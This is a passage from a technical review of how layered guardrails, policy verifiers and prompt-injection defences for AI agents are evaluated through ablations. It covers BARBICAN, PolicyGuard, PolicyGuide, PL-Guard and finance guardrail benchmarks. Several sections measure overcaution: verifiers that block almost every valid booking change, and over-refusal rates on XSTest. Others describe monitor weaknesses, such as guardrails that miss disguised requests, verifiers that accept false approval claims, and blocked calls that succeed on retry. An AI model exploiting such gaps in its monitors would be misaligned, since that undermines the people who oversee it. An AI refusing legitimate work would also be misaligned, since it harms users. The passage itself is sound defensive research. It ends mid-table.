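Deletion can be unreliable even when the inputs include both attacks and harmless inputs. In the simulations, the difference between deletion and substitution depended mainly on the release rule. When the rule could release only a tenth of the routed inputs, deleting the stage and allowing its inputs changed more than nine times as many decisions as substitution did. When it could release half, the ratio was between 1.2 and 1.7. When it could release all of them, the ratio was between 0.24 and 0.68, so the usual ablation would have understated the stage's influence.

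Ordinary deletion thus measures a routed stage fairly if the stage receives a real mixture of inputs, its "no violation" verdict can release a good part of that mixture, and the author states what happens to the inputs when the stage is removed. The last condition is easy to meet. *LocalLSTC* (2026), which concerns agents that operate screen interfaces, has a table that lists which behaviour disappears when each component is removed and what remains or replaces it. Removing its routing, for example, also bypasses error recovery and the final verification.

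The routing must also fit the way the pipeline combines the checks' verdicts. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) describes two arrangements that work. If the second check receives only inputs the first has flagged, the system should block an input only when both checks flag it. If the second check receives only inputs the first has passed, the system should block an input when either check flags it.

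SafeHarness, another research group's defence for agents, combines text patterns with a language model. It calls the model only after a pattern has matched, then raises its detection flag if either the pattern matched or the model reports a problem. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found from the published code that the flag is therefore raised whatever the model answers. The model also rewrites the text that the agent receives, so it may be useful in a way that the flag doesn't measure.

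### An automated check

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş turned substitution into a test for continuous integration, the automatic checks that run whenever developers change a program. They borrowed the idea from mutation testing, in which programmers break a program on purpose to see whether its tests notice. The check works as follows:

1. Run the benchmark on the normal pipeline, and again with every verdict of the stage fixed to "no violation".
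2. Work out the results for a constant "violation" from the normal run, by blocking every routed input.
3. Compare the real stage with both constants by McNemar's test, and raise a flag unless it is significantly better than each.
4. If the admissible set has at least 25 harmless inputs, also compare the stage with random verdicts, and raise a flag if the benchmark cannot tell them apart.

A flag stops the release of the new version unless the developers have declared the stage redundant.

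The researchers planted four faults in 42 configurations of the public cascade that they had not used to tune the check. They compared the check with two simpler methods: a regression check, which tests whether the system's decisions are significantly worse than those of a known good version, and an AUC monitor, which tracks how well the classifier ranks the inputs it receives. The table totals the published counts of configurations in which each method found the fault.

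| Planted fault | Substitution check | Regression check | AUC monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's ranking reversed | 31 | 31 | 36 |
| Most of the ranking replaced by noise | 29 | 32 | 36 |
| Release rule never fires | 42 | 20 | 0 |
| Classifier's threshold drifts | 8 | 15 | 0 |

The substitution check detected every blocked release rule, because blocking the rule left the admissible set empty. The AUC monitor detected none of them, because the classifier had not changed. The monitor was the best of the three at detecting faults in the classifier, and it needs no extra run of the pipeline. The substitution check missed many cases of threshold drift because the stage had got worse but still beat both constants.

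The researchers counted a flag as a false alarm only if it fell on a healthy stage that significantly beat both constants, and the test produced none. In 25 of the 42 configurations, the healthy stage did not significantly beat both constants, and the check flagged it. These flags are informative because the stage was adding little, but they also mean that a team adopting the check might well have to begin by declaring a working stage redundant.

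### Six versions of BARBICAN

The researchers ran the check on six versions from BARBICAN's history. In the two oldest, the gateway's store of known attacks still contained entries from the test corpus. These versions blocked 43.2% of the harmless prompts. They also sent 18,830 inputs to arbitration, with 3,309 harmless ones in the admissible set, so the classifier had many opportunities to help. It did better than random verdicts, but not significantly better than a constant "no violation" verdict.

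The third version introduced the text-splitting fault, and the false positive rate rose to 64.52%. Always answering "no violation" would then have produced 1,740 more correct decisions than the classifier did. Anyone watching the overall results could have noticed a problem.

In the fourth version, the developers removed the test entries from the store. The false positive rate fell to 4.16%, and no harmless inputs remained in the admissible set. The fault was still present, but it now had almost no effect on the results, and correcting it later also made almost no difference. The substitution check showed that in all three later versions the classifier could not improve on always answering "violation". The check could not determine whether the classifier was sound, whereas the AUC monitor flagged every version with the fault.

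This history is partly a reconstruction. The classifier files for the older versions were missing, so the researchers ran each version's code and stored data with the classifier from the version they had evaluated.

### How far the BARBICAN results reach

The study is a preprint about one system, BARBICAN, by the researchers who built it and chose which interventions to run. The results make BARBICAN look bad, so there is little reason to worry that its developers favored their own product. However, researchers proposing a new method benefit from a striking example. The researchers have published a log of every run, which others can use to recalculate the main tables, but they share the scripts for the planted faults only on request.

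The data are a larger weakness, because the group's own generator produced 20,519 of the 25,000 prompts, many of them near-copies of one another. The researchers repeated the simulations on the 6,484 prompts from other sources. Where attacks dominated, the classifiers again did worse than a constant prediction in 88 of 90 configurations. But the researchers could not form a balanced set of routed inputs from these prompts, so the evidence that a routed stage does well on a balanced mixture depends on the generated ones. The evidence that deletion can mislead is stronger, because one well-documented case is enough to show that it happens.

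It is harder to say how often this happens. The researchers surveyed 19 layered defences and found no test with a constant verdict, and no paper reported what share of the inputs reaching a later stage were attacks. But only seven of the 19, including the researchers' own earlier gateway, send a later stage just the inputs that an earlier stage flagged as uncertain or suspicious. The other twelve may have different problems. The researchers used a language model to help classify the papers and then checked its work.

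### Independent ablations

Other groups have also found that a stage's position matters a great deal. *ADR* has a quick triage step that closes clearly harmless cases and passes the rest to a slower reasoning agent. When the developers removed triage and sent everything to the agent, recall rose from 0.667 to 0.805, but the system produced two false positives and costs rose by 29%. Because the developers reported where the inputs went, the result clearly shows that triage was discarding attacks the agent could have caught. The gain is only about five attacks, though. The new recall matches 33 of 41 attacks, but the benchmark has 42, so one task was probably missing from that run.

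Errors of this kind can grow on unfamiliar data. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested a learned router that selects which inputs to forward to a second classifier. On familiar text, it matched or beat a fixed rule while forwarding fewer than 2% of inputs. On disguised text, it did worse than the fixed rule because the first classifier was wrong with high confidence and the router relied on its output. Substituting constants in the second stage would not reveal this problem, since the affected inputs never reach that stage.

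*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* tests a three-layer guardrail in which the first layer flags some user messages as suspicious and the third sends flagged replies to a human reviewer. Removing the first layer therefore also removes a signal that the third layer uses. Attack success rose by 11.1 percentage points without the first layer, but this increase includes both the attacks that the first layer would have stopped and those that the third would have caught because of the flag. Keeping the flag while disabling the first layer's ability to block messages would separate the two effects.

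He preregistered his hypotheses and found similar dependence between layers. Under attack, a filter on retrieved documents raised the share of correct answers by 43.5 percentage points when it was the only defence, but by only 9.7 points when the other two layers were active. The layer that checks finished answers refused so often that it suppressed most of the benefit. All of its refusals occurred because it could not confirm an answer, never because it had found a contradiction, so in practice it behaved rather like a check that always returns "violation".

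The order in which developers add layers also affects their conclusions. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) reports that adding a guard on the user's request raised a research agent's rate of successful defence from 32.41% to 45.06%. A guard on the agent's plan then raised it to 48.43%, and the remaining guards to 53.73%. The paper attributes most of the safety gain to the input stage. This may be true, but the input guard was added first, so its gain may include attacks that the later guards would also have stopped.

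In some systems, one component provides most of the protection. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a filter on the model's output prevented every leak of secret information in 15,000 attacks. The other defences combined still allowed some leaks, but they kept the worst to a severity of 0.10, while each of them alone allowed leaks of 0.9 or higher. A simple count of leaks would therefore have missed part of their value. The comparison is presumably fairly trustworthy, because an output filter can examine every reply and block any of them.

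Removing a safeguard can also change almost nothing because another safeguard compensates for it. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) therefore tested all 16 combinations of four written safety rules for agents in each of two simulated settings. In a setting where agents might misuse another person's login details, removing a rule caused new harm in 1.6% of runs when the remaining rules still gave enough protection, and in 42.2% when they did not. One set of instructions that had lost three rules still seemed safe with the original model, but with a weaker model the agent misused login details in 57.5% of runs.

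Constant substitution would not have exposed this risk, because deleting a redundant rule or fixing its answer has little effect on the results. A flag from the substitution check is therefore a poor reason to delete a safeguard. So and colleagues propose accepting a deletion only if the system stays safe when any one of the remaining rules is also removed. This test might still not justify keeping BARBICAN's classifier, but it would at least distinguish a stage that cannot affect the result from one that matters only when another fails.

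The model behind a guardrail can similarly hide the guardrail's failures by refusing requests that the guardrail missed. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the guardrail's refusals from the model's, which is easy because a blocked request never reaches the model. With the same guardrail and the same harmful requests, the guardrail's share of the refusals was zero when it could not read the form the request came in, 41% to 45% when it read what the attacker had sent, and 99% when the evaluators gave it the plain request behind a disguised one. A guardrail in real use would not have that plain request.

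Zhang and colleagues compared text-only guardrails with guardrails that also read images. In one comparison, a system with a text-only guardrail refused 91 of 100 harmful requests, and one with a guardrail that also reads images refused all 100. The text-only guardrail blocked none of the 91, which the model refused by itself. With a model that refused less often by itself, attacks succeeded about 60% of the time with a text-only guardrail, the same as with no guardrail, and 2% of the time with a guardrail that also reads images.

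## Experiments on what a single verifier needs

The PolicyGuard dialogue verifier checks every call that would change a booking, with no earlier stage filtering these calls, so ablations of its inputs are easier to interpret than those of BARBICAN's arbitration stage. The full version receives the proposed call, the conversation, the results of earlier look-ups, the policy text and, for each tool, a checklist of requirements that GPT 5.4 wrote from the policy in advance. Kang and colleagues built versions without one or more of these inputs and ran each one four times on each of the 50 airline tasks, with GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier.

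The counts below are calculated from the published success rates. The rates for the agent without a verifier come from *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers.

| What the verifier receives besides the call and look-ups | Action trials completed (of 104) | Refusal trials completed (of 96) |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 45 | 83 |
| Policy text and conversation | 27 | 92 |
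| Policy text only | 0 | 95 |
| Checklist and conversation | 30 | 96 |
| Policy text, checklist and conversation | 46 | 96 |

### Removing the conversation

The researchers removed the conversation by deleting everything the customer and the agent had written, but kept the tool calls and their results. The average success rate on action tasks fell from 0.260 to 0.000 because the verifier blocked every change the agent proposed. On refusal tasks alone, the conversation would have appeared slightly harmful, since the average success rate rose from 0.958 to 0.990 without it. It rose because a verifier that blocks nearly everything rarely lets a forbidden change through.

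The zero is unsurprising because the airline policy requires the agent to list the details of any change and obtain an explicit "yes" first, and only the conversation records the "yes". The published prompt also instructs the verifier to treat a required action that did not happen as unmet. The described change to the prompt includes no warning that the conversation is missing, so the verifier may treat a deleted conversation as one in which the agent never asked. This resembles the spoofing that Li and Janson described in neural networks, where removing a component also inserts false information. Telling the verifier to ignore any requirement it could not check would show what the conversation contributes beyond proof of consent.

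On action tasks, the verifier without the conversation behaves exactly like one that always answers "violation", and running the agent without a verifier is equivalent to always answering "no violation". The agent completed 95 of the 200 trials when the verifier lacked the conversation, 119 when it had the policy text and the conversation, and 128 when there was no verifier. The conversation therefore made the verifier much better than one that blocks everything, but still worse on average than no verifier. However, the number of tasks the agent completed in all four trials was one higher with this verifier than without one. Only the verifier that also had the checklist clearly beat both alternatives, with 142 completed trials.

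### Why the call alone is not enough

Kang and colleagues also prove a theorem about guards that receive only the proposed call. Let A be the call and H the history before it, including the conversation and earlier look-ups. Y is 1 if the call complies with the policy and 0 if it doesn't, and p(H, A) is the probability that it complies, given H and A. The guard gives the call a score g(A) between 0 and 1, and its loss is the squared error (Y − g(A))², known as the Brier loss.

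1. For a given history and call, the expected loss is p(1 − p) + (p − g)². The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history, and the second is the cost of giving a score other than p.
2. The guard has to give the same score after every history that leads to the same call. The best score is the average of p over those histories.
3. With that score, the average of the second term is the variance of p across the histories. The lowest possible loss is therefore E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | A)], and the variance term is what the guard loses by not receiving the history.

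Suppose 100 customers book the same flight with identical calls, and 80 of them have confirmed the booking. A guard whose input shows who confirmed can be right every time, but one that receives only the call does best with a score of 0.8, which gives an average loss of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If it has to pass or block, it must treat all 100 calls alike, so it makes at least 20 errors. More computing power doesn't help, because the call doesn't show whether the customer confirmed.

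The theorem is standard and its proof is sound, but neither shows that a verifier must read the conversation. The history includes look-ups, which code can perform directly. If the booking software stored each customer's consent in a field, a few lines of code could check that too.

A verifier that has the relevant information may also fail to use it well. GPT 5.4 completed 26 of the 50 tasks in all four trials with ToolGuard's compiled checks, which do not receive the conversation, and 24 with the verifier that had the conversation and the policy text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with the verifier (37 tasks, compared with 29 with ToolGuard), as did Gemini 2.5 Pro (25, compared with 22).

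A verifier that reads the conversation can also accept false claims made in it. In one trial, the verifier accepted the agent's claim that a gift card with a $200 balance would cover a $192 charge, and only the booking software's own check stopped the call. When simulated customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved their request, the number of refusal tasks that the agent completed in all four trials fell from 24 to 21 with the full verifier and stayed at 18 without a verifier. Kang and colleagues attribute this resistance mainly to an instruction in the prompt to trust only facts that a tool has confirmed. This is plausible, but they did not test a version without the instruction.

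### Removing the policy text

In a separate experiment, Kang and colleagues removed the policy text from the full verifier, leaving the conversation and the checklist. Average success on action tasks fell from 0.442 to 0.288, and the share of calls the verifier blocked rose from 44.1% to 60.1%. Removing the text made no difference on refusal tasks. The researchers conclude that the conversation is causal, while the policy text only augments the checklist.

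However, the experiment changed two things at once. Without the policy text, the verifier had to block a call if any item on the checklist was unmet. In the full version, it can allow a call with an unmet item if the policy doesn't require that item in the circumstances. The better result could come from the policy text, the more lenient rule, or both.

The rule probably matters because the checklist is sometimes stricter than the policy. The researchers compared the two by hand and found that 5 of the checklist's 48 items require something the policy does not. For example, the policy only states how long refunds take, but one item requires the agent to tell the customer this before acting. Under the strict rule, one such item is enough to block a valid call.

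Judging from the published prompts, it appears that the version with the policy text but no checklist also used the strict rule. If so, the agent completed 27 and 30 action trials with the two strict verifiers that were given the conversation, and 46 with the lenient one. The lenient rule might then account for most of the improvement that the researchers attribute to the policy text, and some of the checklist's apparent value.

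The researchers also measured the two losses against different systems. They removed the conversation from a verifier without a checklist, which had an action score of 0.260, so the loss could not have exceeded 26 points. If they had removed it from the full verifier, the loss could have been as large as 44 points. The comparison therefore probably understates the importance of the conversation.

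Most of the policy also remained after the researchers removed its text, because the checklist covers 42 of the policy's 43 requirements at least in part. The researchers didn't test a version that lacked both the policy text and the checklist. As with the two overlapping filters in the earlier example, removing only one is therefore weak evidence of how much the verifier needs at least one of them.

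For the airline policy, the verifier can probably do without the policy text more easily than without the conversation, but there is little evidence that the policy text is only a supplement. Two more versions, one with the checklist alone under the lenient rule and one with everything under the strict rule, would separate the effect of the text from that of the rule. They would be cheap to run, since all 200 airline runs with the full verifier cost about $13. *TACT-Bench* (2026), which tests tool-using agents against adversarial customers, comes closer to a clean comparison by removing only the checklist from a retail version of the verifier.

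### What the checklist adds for different models

Kang and colleagues tested the checklist with four agents, each paired with a verifier built on the same model. The table shows how many of the 50 airline tasks each agent completed in all four trials.

| Agent and verifier | No verifier | Policy text and conversation | With the checklist added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 23 | 24 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36 | 37 | 39 |
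| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 25 | 30 |
| GPT 5.4-mini | 10 | 18 | 18 |

For the three larger models, the verifier adds only one task without the checklist and more with it. For the smallest model, it adds eight tasks without the checklist, and the checklist adds no more. A weaker agent attempts more forbidden changes, so even a crude verifier can catch more.

The checklist's effect also depends on the model. With GPT 5.4, it led to success on two more refusal tasks and three more action tasks. With Gemini, it led to success on six more refusal tasks but one fewer action task. The checklist also made little difference to action tasks in a smaller test with Gemini, which ran each task twice. The agent completed 9 of the 26 tasks in both trials without a checklist, 9 with one that Gemini wrote, and 10 with one that Sonnet wrote.

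### Does the verifier have to be separate?

Kang and colleagues tested having the agent check its own work, which a company might do to save money. They returned each proposed change to the agent, GPT 5.4, with the same policy text and checklist that the separate verifier receives. PASS^4 was 0.460 with no check, 0.500 with the self-check and 0.580 with the separate verifier. All of the improvement was on refusal tasks, where the agent completed 18 of 24 with no check, 20 with the self-check and 24 with the separate verifier. It completed 5 of the 26 action tasks in every case.

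The separate verifier also runs on GPT 5.4, so the difference isn't due to a more capable model. But the verifier considers the call in a fresh prompt written only for that purpose, and its verdict is binding, whereas an agent that reviews its own call presumably decides whether to go ahead. Testing a separate verifier that could only advise would show which of these two differences matters. The comparison also involves only one model and one wording of the self-check.

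Replacing the verifier with a cheaper model hurt performance less than removing it. PASS^4 fell from 0.580 to 0.520, a loss of three tasks, when GPT 5.4-mini checked the calls of the full GPT 5.4 agent. The median time for a passing check fell from 7.9 seconds to 2.6, and the average task took almost no longer than without a verifier. Without the checklist, though, the agent completed 22 tasks with the cheaper verifier, one fewer than on its own.

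### PolicyGuide's graph and tracker

A verifier that checks only changes to the company's records has nothing to check while an agent talks a customer through repairing a phone. In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang and colleagues therefore moved the check to an earlier point, before the agent replies to each customer message. The system works as follows:

1. Before deployment, GPT 5.4 turns the policy into a workflow graph. Each node is a step, such as looking up the customer, asking for confirmation or authorising a change, and has a condition that shows when the step is complete.
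2. When the customer writes, a verifier identifies the customer's open requests and follows each one through the graph to the first step that is not complete.
3. The verifier tells the agent to do that step. Ordinary code stores the position of each request for the next turn.
4. If the agent attempts a change that the workflow has not yet authorised, the software removes the call and runs the verifier again.

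PolicyGuide removes at most one such change per customer message. When the researchers forced an immediate retry in 13 test cases, the retry went through every time.

The researchers support the design with a theorem about timing. An ideal verifier, which can stop any action it checks, can guarantee a valid procedure if and only if it runs before every action that could be the first to break the procedure. A verifier that runs only on changes meets this condition only if the first mistake is always a change. In telecom it often isn't, since an agent can tell a customer to reset a setting before finding out what is wrong, and blocking a later change can't undo that mistake. The researchers acknowledge that PolicyGuide doesn't fully meet the condition either, because the agent can act several times between two customer messages.

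Policies differ greatly in how much the order of steps matters. Kang and colleagues counted the requirements that an agent can meet only after learning the outcome of another required step, and found 27 of 50 in telecom, 2 of 43 in airline, and 1 of 28 in retail. The gains from PolicyGuide partly follow this pattern. With it, the number of tasks that GPT 5.4 completed in all four trials rose from 22 to 70 of 114 in telecom, from 23 to 31 of 50 in airline, and from 68 to 70 of 114 in retail.

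(The paper counts 43 refusal and 71 action tasks in telecom, where the same researchers' earlier paper counted 88 and 26. The overall telecom scores without a verifier are identical, so the tasks seem to be the same and only the labels differ. Separate refusal and action scores for telecom are therefore not comparable between the two papers.)

To find out which part is responsible, the researchers tested two reduced versions. In one, the agent has the graph in its own instructions and no outside verifier. In the other, the outside verifier runs on the same schedule but receives the policy text instead of the graph. Together with the unguided agent and the full system, these versions cover every combination of graph and outside verifier, which lets the researchers calculate the Shapley value of each part. The first four rows show tasks completed in all four trials, and the last two show percentage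 points.

| | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (40 tasks) | Telecom (40 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 23 | 23 | 10 |
| Graph only | 24 | 14 | 13 |
| Tracker only | 26 | 23 | 14 |
| Both parts | 31 | 29 | 27 |
| Shapley value of the graph | 6.0 | −3.8 | 20.0 |
| Shapley value of the tracker | 10.0 | 18.8 | 22.5 |

The value of each part varies by domain. The graph's value is 20 points in telecom but negative in retail. The tracker's value is about twice as high in retail and telecom as in airline, but in retail it adds nothing without the graph. The tracker has a higher value than the graph in all three domains, though only narrowly in telecom.

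In every domain, using both parts together adds more than the sum of their separate gains. In telecom, the graph alone adds 3 tasks and the tracker alone adds 4, but together they add 17. This makes sense because a tracker works better when it can record progress against named steps, and an agent with a long graph in its instructions can easily lose its place.

In retail, the graph alone reduced the number of completed action tasks from 20 to 11 of 36, and it is unclear why. Perhaps the extra instructions distract an agent that already handles these fairly simple requests well. The retail figures come from a 40-task subset that may be unrepresentative. PolicyGuide gained six tasks on this subset but only two on all 114 retail tasks. If the figures come from the same runs, it completed four fewer than the unguided agent on the other 74. The retail Shapley values could be quite different on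 the full set.

The "tracker" that the researchers removed combines four parts: an outside verifier, a stored position, advice at each turn and interception of unauthorised changes. One of these might account for most of the benefit. With all four running, tasks took 5.5 to 5.8 times as long as without PolicyGuide.

As a partial check, Kang and colleagues translated the same telecom graph into the format of FlowAgent, an earlier workflow system that puts the workflow in the agent's instructions and adds code to control the order of tool calls. With FlowAgent, the agent completed 14 of the 40 tasks in all four trials, compared with 13 with the graph alone and 27 with PolicyGuide. Controlling the order of calls seems to help little in a domain where customers carry out many of the steps themselves.

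How much the graph helps also depends on the measure. In 160 telecom trials, the unguided agent reached the correct outcome 79 times, and the agent with only the graph did so 78 times. But the unguided agent followed the required procedure in only 28 of its successful trials, compared with 63 for the agent with the graph. This greater compliance benefits a company whose policy requires diagnosis before repair, but PASS^4 doesn't measure it.

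### Rules that a logic solver applies

PolicyGuide's graph still depends on a language model to decide which steps are complete and what comes next. The PolicyGuard contract engine, an unrelated system, leaves the final decision to software. It checks non-disclosure agreements against one company's negotiating policy (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026, *PolicyGuard*). The tests apply 95 guidelines to each of five real contracts, which gives 475 decisions.

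The engine rewrites each guideline as a tightened rule, which states precisely what makes a contract non-compliant. One such rule concerns contracts that treat everything said in a meeting as confidential without requiring written confirmation. The engine then splits the rule into small true-or-false questions, such as whether the contract covers oral disclosures and whether it requires a written summary of them. A language model answers these questions from the relevant clauses, and a logic solver combines the answers.

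The ablation compares the full engine with GPT-4.1 given different statements of the policy in an ordinary prompt. Each version ran ten times with the model set to minimise randomness.

| What decides | Average accuracy | Correct in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the raw policy | 76.1% | 69.1% |
| Model with a tightened rule | 82.0% | 77.2% |
| Model with both | 84.4% | 79.3% |
| Full engine with logic solver | 93.4% | 92.1% |

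A clearer rule seems to help, and the full engine helps more. However, 86.5% of the decisions in the data are "compliant", so a reviewer that approved every clause would be more accurate than any of the prompted versions, and its accuracy would be the same in all ten runs. (The paper puts the compliant share at roughly 70%, but its own results contradict this.) The ablation reports only accuracy, so part of the rise from 76.1% to 84.4% may have come from the model raising fewer objections overall.

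The evidence for the full engine is stronger. In the main comparison, it scored an F1 of 73.7 on non-compliant clauses, compared with 42.9 for the best of four ordinary prompts. A system that always answered "compliant" would find none of these clauses.

But the last step of the ablation adds more than a solver. The full engine also splits the rule into small questions, selects the relevant clauses, and repairs rules that fail on a test example. Malik and colleagues tested clause selection separately, and F1 was no higher than 42.5, so it probably doesn't explain the improvement. They did not test a version in which the language model answers the small questions and then combines the answers itself. This would show whether the logic solver improves accuracy or whether most of the improvement comes from the small questions. The engine was reasonably accurate with weaker models. With Qwen-3-8B,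 a small open model, it was right 88.2% of the time, more than GPT-4.1 with the best prompt in the ablation.

The engine was impressively consistent but not always correct. It made the same decision in all ten runs in 97.0% of cases and the correct decision in all ten in 92.1%, so it was wrong every time in about 5%. A lawyer can find and correct these errors more easily than intermittent ones, but repeating the check won't reveal them. A company that trusted the engine because it was consistent would keep making the same mistakes.

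The comparison may also favour the engine. Malik and colleagues describe cases in which lawyers corrected a question or a formula after reviewing the results, but they don't appear to say whether those results came from the five test contracts. If they did, the corrections could have improved the engine's results on the test, an advantage the prompted models didn't have. Outsiders can't check this because the policy and contracts are confidential.

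### How detailed the rules should be

*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests coarse and fine formal rules in a guardrail that checks a chatbot's answers. A language model estimates the probabilities of several facts, called predicates, such as whether the request is harmful or whether the answer is a refusal. ProbLog, a programming language for rules with uncertain facts, then combines the probabilities.

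In one example, a user asked how to blow up a balloon and the chatbot refused. The model gave a probability of 0.867 that the answer was a refusal and 0.621 that the request was harmless despite its wording. The rule for over-refusal needs both, so ProbLog multiplied them and obtained about 0.54. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the guardrail told the chatbot to answer. (The multiplication treats the two facts as independent, which is a simplification.)

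The researchers wrote four versions of the policy, with 4, 8, 16 and 24 predicates, and tested them on XSTest, a benchmark with 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Over-refusal is the share of safe prompts that the chatbot refuses or answers with needless limits, and unsafe compliance is the share of unsafe prompts that it answers with harmful help.

| Predicates | Over-refusal | Unsafe compliance |
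|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16.4% (41 prompts) | 2.0% (4 prompts) |
| 8 | 16.0% (40 prompts) | 1.5% (3 prompts) |
| 16 | 14.4% (36 prompts) | 0.5% (1 prompt) |
| 24 | 14.4% (36 prompts) | 0.5% (1 prompt) |

Chatterji and colleagues conclude that more detail helps up to a point. The results fit this, but going from 4 predicates to 16 changed the totals by only five safe prompts and three unsafe ones. A single language model did the scoring, and the trend could have disappeared if it had judged a few prompts differently. The researchers also wrote the policies specifically for this benchmark, XSTest, and the longer versions have predicates for figurative language, fiction and history, which are common sources of harmless but alarming prompts. The extra predicates may therefore help because they suit XSTest, and might not help an airline.

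The PL-Guard experiments also didn't include a version without the logic. The nearest comparison is a guardrail in which a language model judges the whole answer against the policy. This judge made 13 over-refusal errors and 12 unsafe ones, while PL-Guard made 36 over-refusal errors and 1 unsafe one. The judge made fewer errors in total, so it is better if both kinds matter equally, but PL-Guard is better if an unsafe answer is much worse than an unnecessary refusal. The two systems differ both in how they establish the facts and in how they apply the rules, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the different error counts.

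Logic also can't correct a wrong fact. When a user asked how to obtain another person's official record, the model gave a probability of only 0.060 that the request was harmful. The rules then gave a very low probability of unsafe compliance, so the guardrail left the answer unchanged. But because the probabilities were recorded, Chatterji and colleagues could trace the error and see that they needed predicates for other people's records and for the user's authority to request them.

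### Shared findings and recurring confounds

These systems all divide a broad compliance question into smaller ones, as checklist items, graph nodes, contract questions or predicates. The full versions generally did better than versions with only the policy text, and the dialogue verifier and the contract engine still worked fairly well with small models. It is therefore reasonable to expect narrow questions to help a verifier. The size of the benefit is much less predictable, since the checklist added nothing for GPT 5.4-mini and the graph alone made a retail agent worse.

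The most common confound is that an experiment changes both what the verifier receives and how it reaches its decision. The policy-text ablation also introduced a stricter verdict rule, adding PolicyGuide's tracker also added the power to intercept calls, and adding the contract engine's solver also introduced a new set of questions. Testing one more version of each system would have separated the two effects.

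Each ablation also used a checklist, graph or set of rules that the system's developers had prepared specifically for the policy used in the test. An operator with a new policy would have to prepare a new one, and its quality might matter more than any component the researchers removed.

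## Benchmark tests of trained guardrails on unseen policies

For a new policy, the operator gives a trained guardrail model only the policy's text, without a checklist or graph, and the model relies on what it learned in training. Researchers use two kinds of benchmark to test whether such a model can apply a policy that was not in its training data.

One way to test a guardrail on an unseen policy is to run the finished model on a policy from another field. Operators who download a guardrail are in the same position, so the results are easy to apply. The results are harder to explain, because the new test usually differs from the training data in more than the policy. For example, different people wrote the prompts, and a different share of the prompts break a rule.

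A leave-one-domain-out test is more controlled. Researchers divide one dataset into domains, train a model on all but one, test it on the one they left out, and repeat this for every domain. All the data is produced the same way, so a drop in the score is probably due to the change of domain. This also means the test can't show whether the model has learned quirks of how the data was produced.

### From general harms to finance

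Liu and colleagues tested five published guardrails, trained on general lists of harms, on FinancialRisk, a set of 2,333 prompts in eight categories, such as misconduct in financial services and disclosure of confidential information. Each guardrail received the new definitions in its prompt. They also tested the general-purpose model from which each guardrail was built. For comparison, they ran all ten models on Aegis 2.0, a set of prompts about familiar harms such as violence and harassment. The table shows the F1 scores.

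| Guardrail | Aegis, guardrail | Aegis, general model | Finance, guardrail | Finance, general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Safety training seems to have lowered the scores of three of the guardrails in finance by 10 to 16 points. An operator with finance rules would have gotten better results by prompting the original model. Granite Guardian lost only two points between the two sets and scored three points below its general model. The smallest Llama Guard beat its general model, Llama-3.2-1B, but only because that model flags almost everything.

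Comparing different models on the finance set is safer than comparing one model's scores on the two sets, because F1 depends on the share of unsafe prompts. The published precision and recall of the smallest general model imply that at most about 39% of the finance prompts are unsafe, compared with 51% of the Aegis training prompts.

The guardrails mostly lost recall. Llama Guard 3 8B was about as precise in finance as its general model (0.80 and 0.79), but it caught only 55% of the violations, while the general model caught 83%. ShieldGemma 2B raised almost no false alarms (precision 1.00) but missed about half of the violations (recall 0.48). A model could produce this result if it separated violating prompts from safe ones reasonably well but its threshold for flagging them was too high.

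Liu and colleagues' second task, naming the category that an unsafe prompt violated, supports this reading. In finance, four of the five guardrails had a higher F1 than their general models, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that the general models do better on unseen policies in this task too. Llama Guard 3 8B even scored slightly higher in finance (0.53) than on Aegis (0.51). So training did not simply remove the guardrails' ability to connect a prompt with an unfamiliar definition.

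Two of the other test sets, AILuminate and Do-Not-Answer, contain only unsafe prompts, so they can't measure how often a model wrongly flags safe ones. On Do-Not-Answer, Llama Guard 3 8B caught 43% of the prompts and its general-purpose counterpart caught 80%. The guardrail flagged fewer prompts, but this doesn't show that it is worse at telling unsafe prompts from safe ones.

### Training on altered policies

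In ordinary fine-tuning, every training example comes with the same policy text. A model can therefore learn which prompts are unsafe without using the policy at all. Liu and colleagues propose a remedy called augmented policy training, which varies the policy during training. It works as follows:

1. Start with 24,096 Aegis prompts, each with a label under the same twelve-category policy.
2. Copy each unsafe prompt with a shortened policy. The procedure removes between one and five random categories, keeps at least one that the prompt violates, and renumbers the rest. A question about injecting drugs, for example, violates category 5 in the original policy and category 3 after two earlier categories disappear.
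3. Give each safe prompt to a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and ask it to edit a category or add one so that the prompt becomes a violation. The question "Do you think it would be fine for humans to eat any animal?" is safe under the original policy and unsafe under a new category on the treatment of animals. This step produced 7,752 copies with the label changed to "unsafe".
4. If Claude considers a prompt harmless under any plausible policy, keep the label "safe" and remove random categories instead. This produced another 4,138 copies.
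5. Fine-tune the model on the originals and the copies together, 48,192 examples in all.

The researchers applied this to two small general models. The table gives their results in finance.

| Model and training | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 for naming the category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, no further training | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
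| Llama-3.2-1B, altered policies | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-2-2B, no further training | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
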